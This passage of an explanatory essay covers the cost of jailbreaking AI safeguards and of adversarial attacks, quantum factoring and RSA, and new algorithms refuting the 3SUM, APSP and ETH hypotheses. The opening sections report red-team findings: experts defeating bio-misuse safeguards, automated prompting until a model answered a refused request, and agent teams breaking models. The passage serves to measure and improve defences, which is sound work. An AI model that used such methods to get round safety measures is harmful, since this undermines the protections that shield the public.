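For two leading systems released six months apart, the experts took 10 minutes to defeat one's safeguards against biological misuse and more than 7 hours to defeat the other's, about 40 times as long. The quick attack used a publicly known weakness, while the slow one required a new method. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer to develop a similar attack.

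These times depend on the kind of request as well as the model. In one comparison, Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) gives 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The team of testers Davies leads at the institute more recently took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That doesn't show that the chatbot was weaker than the system that took more than 7 hours, because the forbidden subject was different.

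Researchers could combine all these costs into a dollar figure, but they seldom report one. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) examined 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort, which can be the largest expense. For example, at $100 an hour and one cent a query, seven hours of expert work cost $700, while 800 queries cost $8.

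A 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector shows that an attack using fewer queries can take more labour. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. Apruzzese and colleagues report that both teams relied only on their knowledge of the subject. The contest's scoring rewarded using fewer queries, but an attacker with little time might prefer the third-placed team's method.

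### Do real attackers work this way?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real attacker who could make only changes too small for people to notice, but could not find a convincing example. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture to evade a copyright detector, and the viewers won't mind. A spammer can write the whole message from scratch, and a thief can show a stolen phone's camera anything. Yet more than fifty papers on defences gave the attacker a randomly chosen input and allowed only a small change to it.

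Many of those papers used the example of a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues observe that an attacker could knock the sign over instead, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. The car has to cope with missing signs anyway. The researchers doubt the value of a classifier that resists subtle changes but is worse at recognising ordinary signs.

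Apruzzese and colleagues looked for evidence of what attackers do in practice. They found no incident involving adversarial examples or gradients in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. They then obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which was uncertain about some 9,000 samples in July 2022 alone. Most of these were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small number of the rest and found tricks that attackers had known for decades.

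This is good evidence that simple methods often work, but weaker evidence that attackers never use sophisticated ones. A successful attack may go unreported, and a page that fooled the detector completely would not have been among the uncertain cases. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that they can't yet prove the claim in their title. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* notes that an attacker can also do without gradients by testing random changes.

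Research overstates the danger when it assumes access that attackers don't have. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) explains that attackers normally can't see inside a network intrusion detector or send it test queries, and that they can't freely alter the traffic features it examines. Attackers may also have to defeat more than one model. Facebook's spam detection, as Apruzzese and colleagues describe it, had several layers, and the first were meant to stop large-scale attacks such as repeated queries. An attacker would have struggled to learn from the system's response because it was delayed and depended on more than one layer.

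Researchers understate the danger when they limit attackers to small changes or to an input the attackers didn't choose. RobustBench's top model correctly classifies 73.71% of pictures after AutoAttack. An attacker who needs only one error and can try ten unrelated pictures has about a 95% chance of succeeding. Larger changes would raise that chance.

The criticism about access applies less to chatbots, because any user can send them text. The UK institute's 10-minute attack needed neither gradients nor a new discovery. For chatbots, it is probably more realistic to assume that attackers can write whatever they like than that they have free and unlimited queries.

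Apruzzese and colleagues also see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, since most real attackers have limited knowledge. This conflicts with the view that only the strongest attack matters. An attacker chooses the method that works with the least money and effort, so a company deciding what to fix next has good reason to start with such methods. Stopping them doesn't show that a determined attacker would fail.

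### What defences cost to run

A defender usually pays for a defence on every request, although very few requests are attacks. This also makes false alarms a problem. Boreiko and colleagues set their filter to accept 99.9% of normal text, so it wrongly rejects one normal prompt in a thousand. Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, of which 100 are attacks, and the filter catches 90 of them. It also rejects about 1,000 harmless prompts, so only about 8% of its alarms are real:

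90 / (90 + 1,000) ≈ 0.08.

The filter would have to reject fewer than one harmless prompt in 11,000 for half of its alarms to be real. Detecting more attacks would hardly help, since catching all 100 would raise the share of real alarms to only about 9%.

An attack success rate published without figures on how often a system blocks requests or hands them to a weaker model could make the system look good simply because it refuses a great deal. Developers accept some false alarms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 states that the model's filters will continue to block some harmless or borderline requests, although fewer than those of Claude Fable 5 did at launch. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Fable 5 handed about 8% of the tasks in one independent set of tests to a weaker model. Another tester found that it refused nearly all questions on biology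 and cybersecurity.

Adversarial training that runs a ten-step attack on every example needs about eleven gradient calculations per example instead of one, so it takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. The trained model takes no more computation to run than an ordinary one, but it may be less accurate on unaltered inputs.

A developer can also let a language model reason for longer before it answers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tried this with two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without adversarial training. Longer reasoning made a variety of attacks less successful, and in many cases the success rate approached zero, but in some important cases it did not help.

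*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar benefit in smaller open models. But when an attacker could access the intermediate reasoning, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helps most when the model is already fairly robust, so a developer may get more from it after some training on attacks.

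Suppose longer reasoning reduces an attack's chance of success from 1% to 0.1% per try. An attacker then needs about 1,000 tries instead of 100 for a 63% chance of at least one success. If the model also takes ten times as long to answer, an attacker who sends one query at a time needs 100 times as long. But ordinary users also wait ten times as long for each answer, and an attacker with many accounts can send queries in parallel.

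### AI agents as attackers

The need for expert labour limits attackers less when an AI agent can do the work. In the earlier example, the expert's time cost $700 and the queries $8. If an agent could do the expert's part for $50 of computing, the total would fall from $708 to $58. The attacker could also run many copies of the agent at once, whereas skilled people are scarce. A defence that was safe because it took too many expert hours to break could then fail, even if neither the defence nor the attack method had changed.

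Carlini and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench around work that security researchers really do, so an AI system that did well on it would be immediately useful to them. In the March 2025 tests described earlier, the language model that did best against real defences broke 54% of the exercises, while an agent that did worse against real defences broke 75%. Results on exercises can therefore be a poor guide to results against real defences.

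In 2026, Kurakin and colleagues used teams of 16 agents to break into language models that had withstood nearly all attacks from human contests. Human testers also use automation. The Star reports that the UK institute's team sent a model thousands of automated prompts until it answered a dangerous request it had previously refused.

Automation matters most for finding an attack method, since repeating a known one already takes few resources. If agents reduce the resources needed to find a new method, a developer can't assume that a new defence will last as long as earlier ones did.

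### What to report with a success rate

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining exactly what a success rate measures before comparing it with another, and checking the judge's errors separately for each system and attack. Debenedetti and colleagues ask for both total and flagged queries, and Apruzzese and colleagues want human effort included. Together with the effects of repetition, this suggests that a usable report should state:

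- what the attacker was trying to achieve, which targets they faced, and what counted as success;
- what they knew about the system, what they could change, and whether they could adapt to the defence;
- the success rate at several numbers of tries, with the rate for simply repeating the unaltered request as a comparison;
- how the one-try rates varied between targets, including how many targets never failed;
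- the total and flagged queries, computation, money and skilled labour used, including the work of developing the attack;
- how often the judge wrongly counted successes and failures;
- how many ordinary requests the defence blocked, and how much delay and expense it added.

For example, a developer might report that two experts who knew how the defence worked spent 20 hours developing an attack, then tried it on 200 forbidden requests. The attack succeeded on 2% of the requests with one try each, 20% within 100 tries and 35% within 1,000. The service flagged 60% of the queries, and the defence blocked one ordinary request in 2,000. A reader could use these invented figures to work out what the attack would cost on a service that bans accounts, but reporting only "a 2% attack success rate" for the same test would be almost useless.

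## How did quantum computing overturn the assumption that factoring is hard?

How much computation an attack takes also depends on the attacker's type of computer. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer, a machine that calculates with quantum states, could factor large numbers in polynomial time. No quantum computer can yet factor the RSA keys people use, so much of the research since then has been about how large a quantum computer would have to be to do it.

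### What RSA assumes

An RSA public key consists of a number N, the product of two large secret primes, and an exponent e. To encrypt a message m, written as a number below N, the sender computes m^e mod N, the remainder after dividing m^e by N. Anyone who knows the primes can work out a second exponent, d, that reverses this. For example, if the primes are 3 and 11, then N is 33, and if e is 3, d can be 7. The message 4 is encrypted as 4^3 mod 33, which is 31, and computing 31^7 mod 33 recovers the 4.

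The RSA assumption is that no probabilistic polynomial-time algorithm can recover a random message m with more than negligible probability when given its encryption, the exponent e and a randomly generated modulus N. The factoring assumption is that no such algorithm can find the two prime factors of N. Factoring N breaks RSA, but nobody has proved that breaking RSA requires factoring N, so RSA could be broken even if factoring remained hard.

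Researchers attack the two problems separately. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that the agents found ways to forge 1024-bit RSA signatures and factor keys of that length with fewer resources. Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. Another attack from 2026 applies to "textbook" RSA, which has no random padding, but Ferreira (2026), in *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*, describes it as not very practical yet.

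### How hard is factoring on ordinary computers?

Trying every divisor of a 2048-bit number N would take up to 2^1024 divisions. The best practical method, the number field sieve, instead finds two numbers x and y whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by N. N then divides (x − y)(x + y), and x − y often shares a prime factor with N. For example, 10^2 and 3^2 leave the same remainder when divided by 91, and 10 − 3 and 10 + 3 are its factors, 7 and 13. For a large N, the sieve collects a huge number of values that factor into small primes, then solves a system of linear equations to combine some of them into squares.

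Its running time is roughly

exp(1.923 (ln N)^(1/3) (ln ln N)^(2/3)),

which grows faster than any polynomial in the length of N but more slowly than an exponential. The formula gives about 2^87 for a 1024-bit N and 2^117 for a 2048-bit one. It omits smaller terms, so it is better for comparing sizes than for predicting how long one calculation will take. The usual rating for 2048-bit RSA is 112 bits, while the blog post *New RSA number factored* puts it at 107. Even 2^107 operations would take five million years at 10^18 a second.

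Researchers test these estimates on challenge numbers, which are named for their length in either decimal digits or bits. In 2020 a French and American team factored RSA-250, which has 829 bits, and set a record that stood until 2026. According to UC San Diego's *New record set for cryptographic challenge*, this took 2,700 years of processor-core time on tens of thousands of machines. In September 2026 Eric Lu, of the AI company Cognition, factored the 862-bit RSA-260. Later that month Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, published the factors of an 896-bit number, found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics processors (GPUs). The calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years.

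The website *Is RSA broken?* (2026) attributes these records to faster engineering, not new mathematics. It estimates from the formula that a 1024-bit key would take about 30 times as much work as RSA-896, or 900 GPU-years, which 2,048 GPUs could complete in a little over five months. A 2048-bit key would take about 3.5 × 10^10 times as much work as RSA-896, or 10^12 GPU-years, so ten million GPUs would need 100,000 years. This extrapolation is rough because it ignores limits on memory and communication between processors.

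Better software and hardware can also reduce the computing time needed to factor larger numbers. Thome (2024), in *Large-scale computations for PKC*, gives about 1,500 core-years for a 768-bit number in 2009 and about 1,000 for a 795-bit number in 2019.

### New theorems about factoring

The sieve's running time depends on unproved guesses about how often numbers split into small primes. In November 2026 Google released a paper by its AI research system Cogentic that gives a randomised algorithm with a proved running time of the same general form. According to Yang (2026), in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论*, this was the first improvement in the proved bound for randomised algorithms since 1992. But the new algorithm's constant is at least 105, compared with 1.92 for the sieve. With 105 in the formula above, factoring a 2048-bit number would take about 2^6,400 steps, far more than trying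 every divisor would take.

Rousseau (2026), in *Deterministic Factoring in Time N^o(1)*, proved that an algorithm without random choices can factor any N in time that grows more slowly than any fixed power of N. The previous bound was about N^(1/5), or 2^410 for a 2048-bit number. The sieve already appears to meet the new bound, so this theorem doesn't make real keys easier to factor either.

Rumours of a practical breakthrough spread in the same weeks. America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026) had found no demonstration on a key of realistic size as of 28 November. Two days later, Anthropic published a paper about theoretical attacks on post-quantum schemes, which are meant to resist quantum computers. Ferreira (2026) reports in *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* that the paper does not affect RSA.

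### From factoring to finding a period

Shor's algorithm ends with the same trick as the sieve, two squares that leave the same remainder, but it finds them in another way:

1. Choose a random number a below N. If a shares a factor with N, the work is already done.
2. Find the period r of a^x mod N, which is the smallest positive r for which a^r leaves a remainder of 1. The remainders repeat every r steps.
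3. If r is odd, or if a^(r/2) leaves a remainder of N − 1, start again with another a.
4. Otherwise, compute the greatest common divisor (gcd) of N with a^(r/2) − 1 and with a^(r/2) + 1. These are the primes.

For N = 15 and a = 7, the powers of 7 leave remainders 7, 4, 13, 1 in a repeating cycle when divided by 15, so the period is 4. Half the period is 2, and 7^2 = 49, so the factors are gcd(49 − 1, 15) = 3 and gcd(49 + 1, 15) = 5.

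The method works because (a^(r/2) − 1)(a^(r/2) + 1) equals a^r − 1, which is a multiple of N. Step 3 ensures that neither bracket is a multiple of N, so each is divisible by exactly one of the two primes. The choice a = 14 fails because its period is 2, so a^(r/2) leaves a remainder of 14, which is N − 1. When N is the product of two different odd primes, at least half of the possible choices in step 2 succeed.

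An ordinary computer can do every step quickly except finding the period. It can compute any single power by repeated squaring, but the period for a 2048-bit N usually has hundreds of digits, so the computer can't list the powers until they repeat.

### What the quantum Fourier transform contributes

A register of ordinary bits holds one number at a time, while a register of qubits, their quantum equivalent, can hold a superposition of many numbers. Each number has an amplitude that determines how likely a measurement is to return it. Amplitudes can reinforce or cancel each other, as waves do.

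For N = 15 and a = 7, the quantum computer starts with a superposition of all x from 0 to 255 and computes 7^x mod 15 in a second register. Suppose it then measures the second register and gets 4. The first register now contains only the values of x that give 4, which are 2, 6, 10 and so on up to 254. The attacker needs the spacing between these values, but measuring the first register now would return only one of them at random. Repeating the process to get a second value wouldn't solve this, because the new run would probably produce a list with a different starting point.

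The quantum Fourier transform converts this spacing into something a measurement can reveal. It gives each possible output an amplitude that sums contributions from every x in the list. At multiples of 256/4 = 64, the contributions reinforce each other, and everywhere else they cancel. The computer therefore returns 0, 64, 128 or 192, each with probability 1/4, regardless of where the list starts.

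Dividing by 256 turns 64 into 1/4 and 192 into 3/4, and the denominator of both fractions is the correct period, 4. An output of 128 becomes 1/2, which would mean a period of 2, but an ordinary computer can quickly check that 7^2 does not leave a remainder of 1. An output of 0 gives no information. After an output of 0 or 128, the attacker runs the calculation again. For larger numbers, the outputs are usually close to the exact multiples rather than equal to them, so the attacker uses a standard method for approximating fractions to recover the period.

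Shor's algorithm works because the powers repeat regularly, which lets the unwanted outputs cancel. People sometimes describe a quantum computer as trying every answer at once, which is misleading because a measurement returns only one of them.

Computing the powers takes most of the work. The method in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) uses about 0.3n^3 Toffoli gates, which are basic operations on three qubits, to factor an n-bit number. Doubling the key length therefore multiplies the number of gates by about eight. On an ordinary computer, doubling it from 1024 to 2048 bits multiplies the work by about a billion, according to the sieve's formula.

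### Discrete logarithms and elliptic curves

Many other systems rely on the discrete logarithm problem. The attacker knows a prime p, a number g and the remainder h when g^s is divided by p, and has to find s. Shor's 1994 work covers this problem too, using a repeating pattern in g^x h^y mod p. Raising x by s and lowering y by 1 leaves the result unchanged, because h equals g^s mod p. For p = 7, g = 3 and h = 6, the secret is s = 3, and both 3^1 × 6^1 and 3^4 × 6^0 leave a remainder of 4. Applying a quantum Fourier transform to the registers that hold x and y reveals the pattern, from which the attacker can calculate s.

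Elliptic-curve cryptography replaces multiplication with a rule for adding points on a curve. The public key is a starting point added to itself s times, and the attacker again has to find s. No known version of the sieve works on well-chosen curves, so elliptic-curve keys can be much shorter. According to *Space-Efficient Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Resource Estimation* (2026), NIST rates a 256-bit curve at 128 bits of security, about the same as 3072-bit RSA.

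Shor's method needs only a repeating pattern and a fast way to combine points, and elliptic curves have both. The short keys used in elliptic-curve cryptography become a weakness, because the quantum computer has smaller numbers to work with.

### What Shor overturned

Shor's 1994 result cast doubt on the practice of assuming that factoring is hard without specifying the kind of computer. It did not refute the assumption that ordinary computers can't factor large numbers quickly.

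Theorists had justified this with the extended Church-Turing thesis, according to which an ordinary computer that can make random choices can simulate any realistic computing device with at most a polynomial slowdown. If that is true, "polynomial time" means the same thing for every machine anyone could build. The thesis is an unproven claim about the physical world.

Shor's algorithm means that at least one of these statements is true:

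- The extended Church-Turing thesis is false.
- Nobody can build a large, reliable quantum computer, even in principle.
- Ordinary computers can factor in polynomial time, by a method nobody has published.

Most researchers expect the first. Whether the assumption behind RSA holds therefore depends on the attacker's computer. It is false for attackers who can run a quantum computer for polynomial time, but it has been neither proved nor refuted for attackers with ordinary computers. Older reductions from factoring, such as the one for the Blum-Blum-Shub generator, are still correct, but they give no protection against a quantum attacker.

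### Why ordinary ciphers survive

A good cipher such as AES has no known repeating pattern for Shor's method to use. In 1996 Lov Grover found a quantum algorithm that searches any list of 2^n possibilities in about 2^(n/2) steps. Against a cipher with no weakness except its key length, this halves the security level, from 128 bits to 64 for a 128-bit key. Researchers have proved that no quantum algorithm that only tests keys can do substantially better. A 256-bit key restores the level to 128 bits.

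Even 64 bits is less alarming here than it sounds, because Grover's steps have to run one after another. At a microsecond each, 2^64 steps would take about 585,000 years. Using a million machines would make an ordinary key search a million times faster but Grover's search only a thousand times faster, so it would still take about 585 years. A microsecond per step is optimistic for the attacker, since each step has to run the whole cipher on the quantum computer.

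### How large a quantum computer would it take?

Operations on real qubits sometimes go wrong. If roughly one in a thousand does, a calculation with billions of them has almost no chance of finishing correctly. Engineers therefore combine many physical qubits into one logical qubit and continually detect and correct errors. An estimate of the machine needed to break RSA has to cover the algorithm, the error correction and the hardware.

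Gidney and Ekerå estimated that 20 million physical qubits could factor a 2048-bit number in eight hours. They assumed a flat grid of superconducting qubits, each connected only to its neighbours, with an error rate of one in a thousand and a round of error correction every microsecond. The number of qubits multiplied by the running time was a hundred times lower than in comparable earlier estimates.

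Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, cut back the time-saving part of the design to use fewer qubits. The calculation uses approximate arithmetic and takes about nine runs on average. It needs 1,399 logical qubits, compared with about 6,200 by the 2019 formula, but 6.5 billion Toffoli gates instead of 2.6 billion. The attack would take less than a week. The 2019 design used 20 million qubits for eight hours, or 160 million qubit-hours, while a million qubits for a week is 168 million. Much of the reduction in qubits may therefore have come from running a smaller machine for longer, though a smaller machine is also easier to build.

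Estimates in 2026 were much lower, mostly because they assumed different hardware or more compact error-correcting codes. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026) cites a design called Pinnacle that would break 2048-bit RSA with 100,000 physical qubits. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) uses individual atoms as qubits, which the machine can move so that distant qubits can interact.

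In October, Londe (2026) estimated in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* that the attack would need 23,000 qubits and 3.14 days. Cat qubits are superconducting circuits designed to make bit flips, one of the two basic kinds of error, very rare. The estimate assumes that no bit flips happen during the calculation, which in practice means about one per qubit every 100 years. If each qubit has about one bit flip an hour instead, the attack would need about 45,000 qubits.

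| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 2048-bit RSA | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | 2048-bit RSA | under 1 million | under a week |
| Londe, 2026 | 2048-bit RSA | 23,000 | 3.14 days |
| Londe, 2026, faster version | 2048-bit RSA | 611,000 | 1.25 hours |
| Londe, 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | at most 30,000 | 1 hour |

The curve in the last row is secp256k1, which Bitcoin uses. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes two quantum circuits for attacking it, one with 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates and the other with 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. Even the larger gate count is about one-seventieth of Gidney's for 2048-bit RSA, although the curve is harder to break than RSA on an ordinary computer. The paper supports its figures with a zero-knowledge proof,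 which lets others check that the circuits exist without seeing them.

By October, Ivezic (2026), in *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound*, had examined an 893-qubit circuit for adding points on this curve, the main repeated step of the attack. Using a quarter fewer logical qubits doesn't necessarily make the physical machine a quarter smaller, because the amount of error correction needed also depends on the number of gates.

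### How close is the hardware?

As of 1 December 2026, *Is RSA broken?* gave 21 as the largest number factored by running Shor's algorithm on quantum hardware. But *New RSA number factored* states that quantum computers cannot factor even 21 "without cheating". With such small numbers, designers can simplify the circuit by using what they already know about the answer.

Sceptics also question the assumptions behind the estimates. Ivezic (2026), in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates*, points out that Gidney's figure assumes a grid with no defective qubits. On a real chip, error correction has to work around defects, which takes extra qubits. Londe's low figure depends on a bit-flip rate that engineers would have to maintain across tens of thousands of qubits at once. The mathematician Gil Kalai goes further and argues that noise will always prevent large-scale quantum computing.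 If he is right, Shor's algorithm gives no reason to doubt the extended Church-Turing thesis.

The best evidence against Kalai's view comes from experiments on error correction. In December 2024 Google reported that a logical qubit on its 105-qubit Willow chip made fewer errors when the researchers spread it over more physical qubits, as the theory predicts. In 2025 physicists at Caltech held an array of 6,100 atoms that could serve as qubits, but did not run a calculation on the whole array. These experiments showed error correction and large numbers of qubits separately, but an attack on RSA needs both in the same machine, running for hours or days.

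Optimists reply that the largest number factored so far is a poor measure of progress. A quantum computer can factor hardly anything until it has good error correction, after which larger keys take only moderately more work. In Gidney's design, factoring a 2048-bit number takes about twice as many logical qubits and six times as many gates as factoring a 1024-bit number. So there may be little warning between the first impressive factorisation and the first broken key. Londe proposes an intermediate test, a 512-bit discrete logarithm, which would take about 6,700 cat qubits and 21 minutes.

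The sceptics' objections are good reasons to distrust any particular date, but they don't make RSA safe for information that must stay secret for decades. An attacker can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once a large enough quantum computer exists, which is one reason governments have already set deadlines for replacing RSA.

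## How do hardness assumptions fail through new algorithms?

A hardness assumption can fail because someone finds a better algorithm for machines that already exist, whereas Shor's algorithm threatens RSA only if someone builds a large quantum computer. The result may be a practical break, which solves problems of the size people use, on hardware an attacker can obtain. It may be an asymptotic refutation, which proves that an assumption about growing inputs is false, although the new algorithm may be slower than the old ones on every input that occurs in practice. Or it may be a weakening, which leaves a system unbroken but removes one of the reasons for trusting it.

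### SIKE

SIKE was a post-quantum scheme for agreeing on a secret key over a public channel. In July 2022 NIST selected SIKE as one of four candidates for further study in its competition for new standards. Later that month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (2022). Their program recovered a key at SIKE's lowest security level in about an hour on one processor core.

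SIKE uses elliptic curves, but its secret is a route from one curve to another, so Shor's method for discrete logarithms doesn't apply. Each step is an isogeny, a map between curves that respects the rule for adding points. At the lowest security level, one user starts from a public curve, takes 137 steps with about three choices at each, and publishes the curve at the end. There are about 3^137 (or 2^217) possible routes, and nobody knows a fast way to find the right one from the two curves alone.

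The two users also have to arrive at the same secret, so each publishes where their secret route sends two agreed points. Castryck and Decru used these points to test guesses about the route, using Ernst Kani's 1997 theorem about surfaces made by combining two elliptic curves. The attacker guesses a step of the route and uses the published points to build a map from one such surface to another. The second surface splits into two curves if the guess is right, and almost certainly doesn't if the guess is wrong.

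An attacker can therefore work out the route a little at a time, confirming each part before moving to the next. This takes a few hundred tests instead of up to 2^217. The first version of the attack relied on a known property of SIKE's starting curve, but other researchers removed that condition within weeks, so a different curve would not have saved the scheme. The attack needs the published points, so it does not solve the general problem of finding a route from the two curves alone.

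### Rainbow

Rainbow, a digital signature scheme from 2005, was a finalist in the same competition. Its public key is a list of quadratic equations. The message determines the right-hand sides, and a signature is a solution. Anyone can check a signature by substituting it into the equations, but solving quadratic equations in many unknowns is NP-hard in general.

The owner of the key can solve the equations because they have a hidden pattern. The unknowns are of two kinds, "oil" and "vinegar", and no term multiplies two oil unknowns together. In the equation v² + 3vo + 2o = 11, for example, the owner can set the vinegar unknown v to 1. This leaves 1 + 5o = 11, a linear equation with the solution o = 2. The owner hides the pattern by mixing all the unknowns together before publishing the equations. Rainbow stacks two layers of this construction for efficiency.

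In *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* (2022), Ward Beullens found that the second layer reveals the pattern. He looked for a hidden vector, a list of 96 numbers that satisfies 64 quadratic equations and would reveal the rest of the key. The attacker picks a random input and derives 64 linear equations from it. Because of the layers, some hidden vector also satisfies these linear equations about one time in 16. Each linear equation eliminates one unknown, which leaves 64 quadratic equations in only 32 unknowns. A system with so many more equations than unknowns is much easier to solve.

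The attack took an average of 53 hours on a laptop against the lowest security level in Rainbow's second-round submission. It exploits Rainbow's second layer, so it does not apply to the older single-layer scheme.

### 3SUM and shortest paths

Theorists had used the assumptions that failed in October 2026 to explain why nobody could find faster algorithms for many everyday problems. Hardly any data relied on these assumptions for protection.

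3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three of n given numbers add up to 0, as −7, 1 and 6 do. The textbook method takes about n² steps. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the shortest distance between every two points in a network of n points, and the textbook methods take about n³ steps. Decades of work had sped these methods up only by factors that grow more slowly than any power of n. The 3SUM hypothesis is that no algorithm solves 3SUM in O(n^(2−ε)) steps for any constant ε above zero, where O(...) means "at most a constant times" for large n. The APSP hypothesis is that no algorithm solves APSP in O(n^(3−ε)) steps. Both hypotheses are about whole numbers whose size is at most a fixed power of n.

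Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) disproved the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which gives algorithms that take O(n^1.9992) steps for 3SUM and O(n^2.9995) for APSP.

Anthropic's model Claude discovered the central algorithm after an employee asked it to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that rely on a related problem being hard for random inputs. Claude instead found a fast algorithm for random inputs, then one for all inputs, in a session of 16 million tokens (word fragments) with no human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the result. Claude then verified the main theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

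Theorists had proved reductions showing that a fast algorithm for a certain problem about triangles in networks would also give fast algorithms for 3SUM and APSP. Since nobody expected such algorithms, they took this as strong evidence that the triangle problem was hard. Claude then solved a version of the triangle problem quickly, and the same reductions produced the new algorithms for 3SUM and APSP.

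The triangle problem can be restated as computing selected entries of the product of two matrices (tables of numbers). Suppose the first matrix has N rows and 100 columns, the second has 100 rows and N columns, and we need a tenth of the N² entries in their product. Each entry takes about 100 multiplications, so computing them one by one takes about 10N² operations. The best known method for computing the whole product takes slightly more than N². The new algorithm takes about N²/1.3, apart from a constant factor. It follows a recursive method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, but skips the branches that contribute only to unwanted entries. The theorem behind this figure requires N to be at least 100^18, or 10^36.

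Even if we ignore the constant factors, the gain is tiny. For a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is only 1.6% smaller than n². The number of steps falls by half only when n reaches 2^1250, or 2^2000 for APSP. The observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms. Alman and Vassilevska Williams add that the hidden constant factors are "enormous". Computer scientists call an algorithm galactic if it is faster only on inputs too large ever to occur.

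The exponents will probably fall further. The reductions only needed to preserve some of the saving in time, and the one from the triangle problem to 3SUM keeps just a quarter of it. Other researchers have also found simpler methods. Six weeks after the first paper, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) solved 3SUM for whole numbers in about five pages, using random choices. Its algorithm scrambles the numbers and treats each one as the set of positions where its binary form has a one. For example, 5 is 101 in binary and 2 is 010. They have no ones in the same position, so combining their sets gives 111, or 7, which is also their sum. A fast method for combining sets can therefore find sums, if the scrambling makes the sets disjoint often enough.

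The same approach works when k numbers have to add up to zero, for any odd k. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had listed this problem among those their method could not speed up. Chan and colleagues' result refutes the k-SUM hypothesis for odd k, but the even cases remain open.

Many other problems lost their evidence of hardness without getting a faster algorithm. For example, theorists had shown that a fast algorithm for deciding whether three of n points in the plane lie on a line would solve 3SUM quickly. The reduction doesn't work in the other direction, so nobody now knows whether the geometric problem is easy or hard.

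### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Alman and Vassilevska Williams saw little sign that their technique would work for satisfiability. A different method succeeded three weeks later.

In 3-SAT, the standard version of that problem, the formula has n true-or-false variables, and each clause requires at least one of up to three conditions to hold. Trying every assignment takes about 2^n steps. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) mentions an algorithm from 1985 that takes about 1.618^n steps, or 2^(0.69n). Later algorithms reduced the constant 0.69, but the exponent remained proportional to n.

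The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, states that for some constant ε above zero, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in O(2^(εn)) steps. To refute it, someone would have to show that 3-SAT can be solved within that bound for every ε above zero, however small.

OpenAI announced a refutation by one of its models on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic published its own the next day. Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million tokens and no human input. The notation o(n) means something that grows more slowly than n. Both algorithms do more than ETH ruled out, because they count the satisfying assignments instead of only deciding whether one exists. As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, state the result,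 the number of steps is

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))).

Both companies formalised their results in Lean. A computer can confirm that a proof is valid, but someone still has to check that the formal theorem matches the one in the paper. Szeider did this for OpenAI's version in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that it correctly states the intended result, with a somewhat weaker bound that still refutes ETH. According to Cook, Shiva Kintali posted a simplified explanation of OpenAI's proof on the day of the announcement.

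The fraction log log n / √(log n) approaches zero, which is why ETH is false, but very slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and a hidden constant of 1, the exponent would be 0.97n for a million variables, which is slower than the algorithm from 1985. It would be 0.66n for 2^100 variables and 0.13n for 2^10,000.

The real constants are much less favourable. Szeider calculated how large an input must be before OpenAI's algorithm does anything other than try every assignment. The best version tries every assignment on all inputs with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and the version in the main text does so on all inputs with fewer than 2^(10^10) variables. No computer could store a formula large enough for either version to differ from exhaustive search.

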